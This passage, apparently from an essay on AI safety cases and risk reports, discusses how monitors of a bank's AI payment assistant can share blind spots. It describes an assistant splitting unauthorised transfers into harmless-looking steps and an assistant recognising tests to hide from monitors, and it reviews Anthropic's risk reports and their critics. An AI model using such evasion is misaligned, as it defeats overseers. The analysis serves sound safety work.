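Like AI judges, monitors built on similar models may share blind spots from their training. They may also read the same log, in which case neither can detect what the log leaves out. Even unrelated monitors can miss the same cases if some cases are hard for both. For example, the assistant might spread the work over many harmless-looking steps in one tenth of unauthorised transfers. If each monitor misses 82% of these transfers and 2% of the rest, it misses 10% overall. Even if the misses are independent within each type, both monitors miss 0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02², or about 6.8%, of all unauthorised transfers.

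A single fault can also disable several safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off both the bioweapon filters and the logging of suspicious conversations. For about eleven months, it affected the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. A safety case that counted the filters and the logs as independent protections would have been wrong. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

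The bank should therefore plant test cases and count how many get past all its checks, instead of multiplying the separate miss rates. It would probably gain more from a different kind of check than from a third language model. For example, a phone call to the customer before a large payment could catch a transfer that looks normal in every log.

The same reasoning applies to the sub-claims. An assistant that can recognise tests may also be better at hiding from monitors. Discovering that it can recognise tests could therefore undermine both the claim about its tendencies and the claim about detection, though the payment limit would still hold.

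### When objectives conflict

Improving an AI system on one objective can make it worse on another. In Pitsiorlas and colleagues' experiment, training for demographic parity more than quadrupled the equal-opportunity gap. In Ladner and colleagues' image classifiers, training for provable robustness to larger changes was accompanied by a 26-point fall in ordinary accuracy. Safety goals may also conflict with each other. Feakins and colleagues mention that training on human feedback may make a model less likely to give dangerous answers but more likely to flatter.

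Those measurements don't show how fairness and robustness trade off in the bank's own screener, so the bank has to measure that itself. The screener approves 56% of 1,000 applicants from group A and 44% of 1,000 from group B. Many people in group B score just below the cutoff of 0.60. If the bank lowers the cutoff to 0.57 for everyone, it approves another 20 people from group A and 80 from group B, and the gap narrows from 12 percentage points to 6. But more applicants now score close to the cutoff. If a small error on the form can move a score by 0.01, the number of decisions such an error could flip rises from 40 to 80.

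| | Cutoff 0.60 | Cutoff 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gap | 12 points | 6 points |
| Decisions that a small error cannot flip | 98% | 96% |
| Combined score | 93 | 95 |

The combined score is the average of the second row and 100 minus the gap. It rises by two points, but a manager who saw only that number would not learn that another 40 people could lose or gain a loan because of a typing mistake. The ranking also depends on the weights. If the bank gave robustness more than three times the weight of fairness, the old cutoff would score higher. Whoever sets the weights is therefore deciding which applicants bear the errors, and the total does not show that decision.

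Setting separate limits for fairness and robustness lets the bank see the trade-off between them. The old cutoff breaks the bank's 10-point limit on the approval gap, and no amount of robustness should make up for that. To reduce the conflict, loan officers could, for example, check the income of the 80 applicants near the new cutoff, which would take 20 hours at 15 minutes each. The bank would also have to count the extra defaults among the 100 people it newly approves.

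Some conflict will usually remain. In traditional safety engineering, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. UK safety regulation lets the owner stop when the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The bank's risk owner should record which option they rejected and why, so a later reviewer can challenge the choice.

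### Anthropic's risk reports and their critics

In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial version of such a document, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), along with one internal review and one by METR. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in February and covered four kinds of catastrophic risk. It argues that Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because the model cannot yet do all the work that research requires.

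The company's own tests gave this argument little support. On one set of research tasks, the model scored 0.613, above the 0.6 cutoff that Anthropic used to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether the model, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to Anthropic, none of them thought the model met the entry-level researcher threshold.

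METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judges this evidence inadequate. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the published result would have been the same if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%. Anthropic followed up with the five people who had initially chosen a higher answer, but not with those whose answers implied low risk. METR (2026) points out that one of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic should not have counted that person as a "no". METR also objects that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction.

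METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. METR (2026) similarly agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's separate sabotage report for the same model but found several of the supporting claims weak. Public use is reasonable evidence about a model after release, but a developer cannot have it when deciding whether to release the model.

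Anthropic's August report had a more elaborate argument about misalignment. Its central claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight. Anthropic concedes that many of the report's other claims would fail if this one were false. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects to treating the eight routes to catastrophe listed in the report as if they were the only ones. Anthropic had already planned for those eight, so ruling them out provides little evidence about a route it did not think of. The contractor platforms, from another part of the report, are an example of something Anthropic had not considered in February. According to The Next Web, it has since revised its February rating of the risk from very low to low.

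### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* objects to safety cases mainly because writing one puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe. The pressure to argue this is worse if the company would release the model anyway, because a weak case then only makes the company look bad. Redwood Research would prefer a risk report that collects the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and gaps in knowledge. Outside reviewers with no financial ties to the company would check the report and its redactions, and ideally outsiders would write it.

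The best reply is that a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Without that burden, a company can avoid looking for evidence of danger, and a report that finds no compelling evidence sounds like permission to go ahead. If the company has to argue that its system is safe and fails, outsiders have a reason to demand a pause. Redwood Research agrees that developers should bear the burden, but expects them to write bad safety cases and doubts that exposing a bad case would stop a release. It suggests putting the safety case inside the risk report, where reviewers can criticise it.

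The new name alone does not remove the bias. Anthropic's February document was a risk report, yet in the survey behind it, Anthropic asked staff about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". But the August report disclosed the failed filters and corrected an earlier rating. Mowshowitz was initially sceptical of the reports and now values them for such disclosures.

Another proposed remedy is a "risk case", a separate document arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues note that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases. They think the objection applies mainly to "paper safety", in which a safety case is used merely to approve decisions managers have already made. In their view, a good case is built by collecting evidence of risk throughout development, while engineers can still change the design. This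 defence is fair, but the evidence helps only if the people in charge are willing to change the design.

Outside review also takes time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists review capacity among the main challenges, and METR needed more than seven weeks for a section of about five pages. The bank can make the reviewer's job easier by setting the limits and the defeating conditions before the tests begin. It should also prepare a version of the assistant that answers questions but cannot move money. The staff who write the case will find it much harder to admit that the evidence falls short if the only alternative to approval is to scrap the project.
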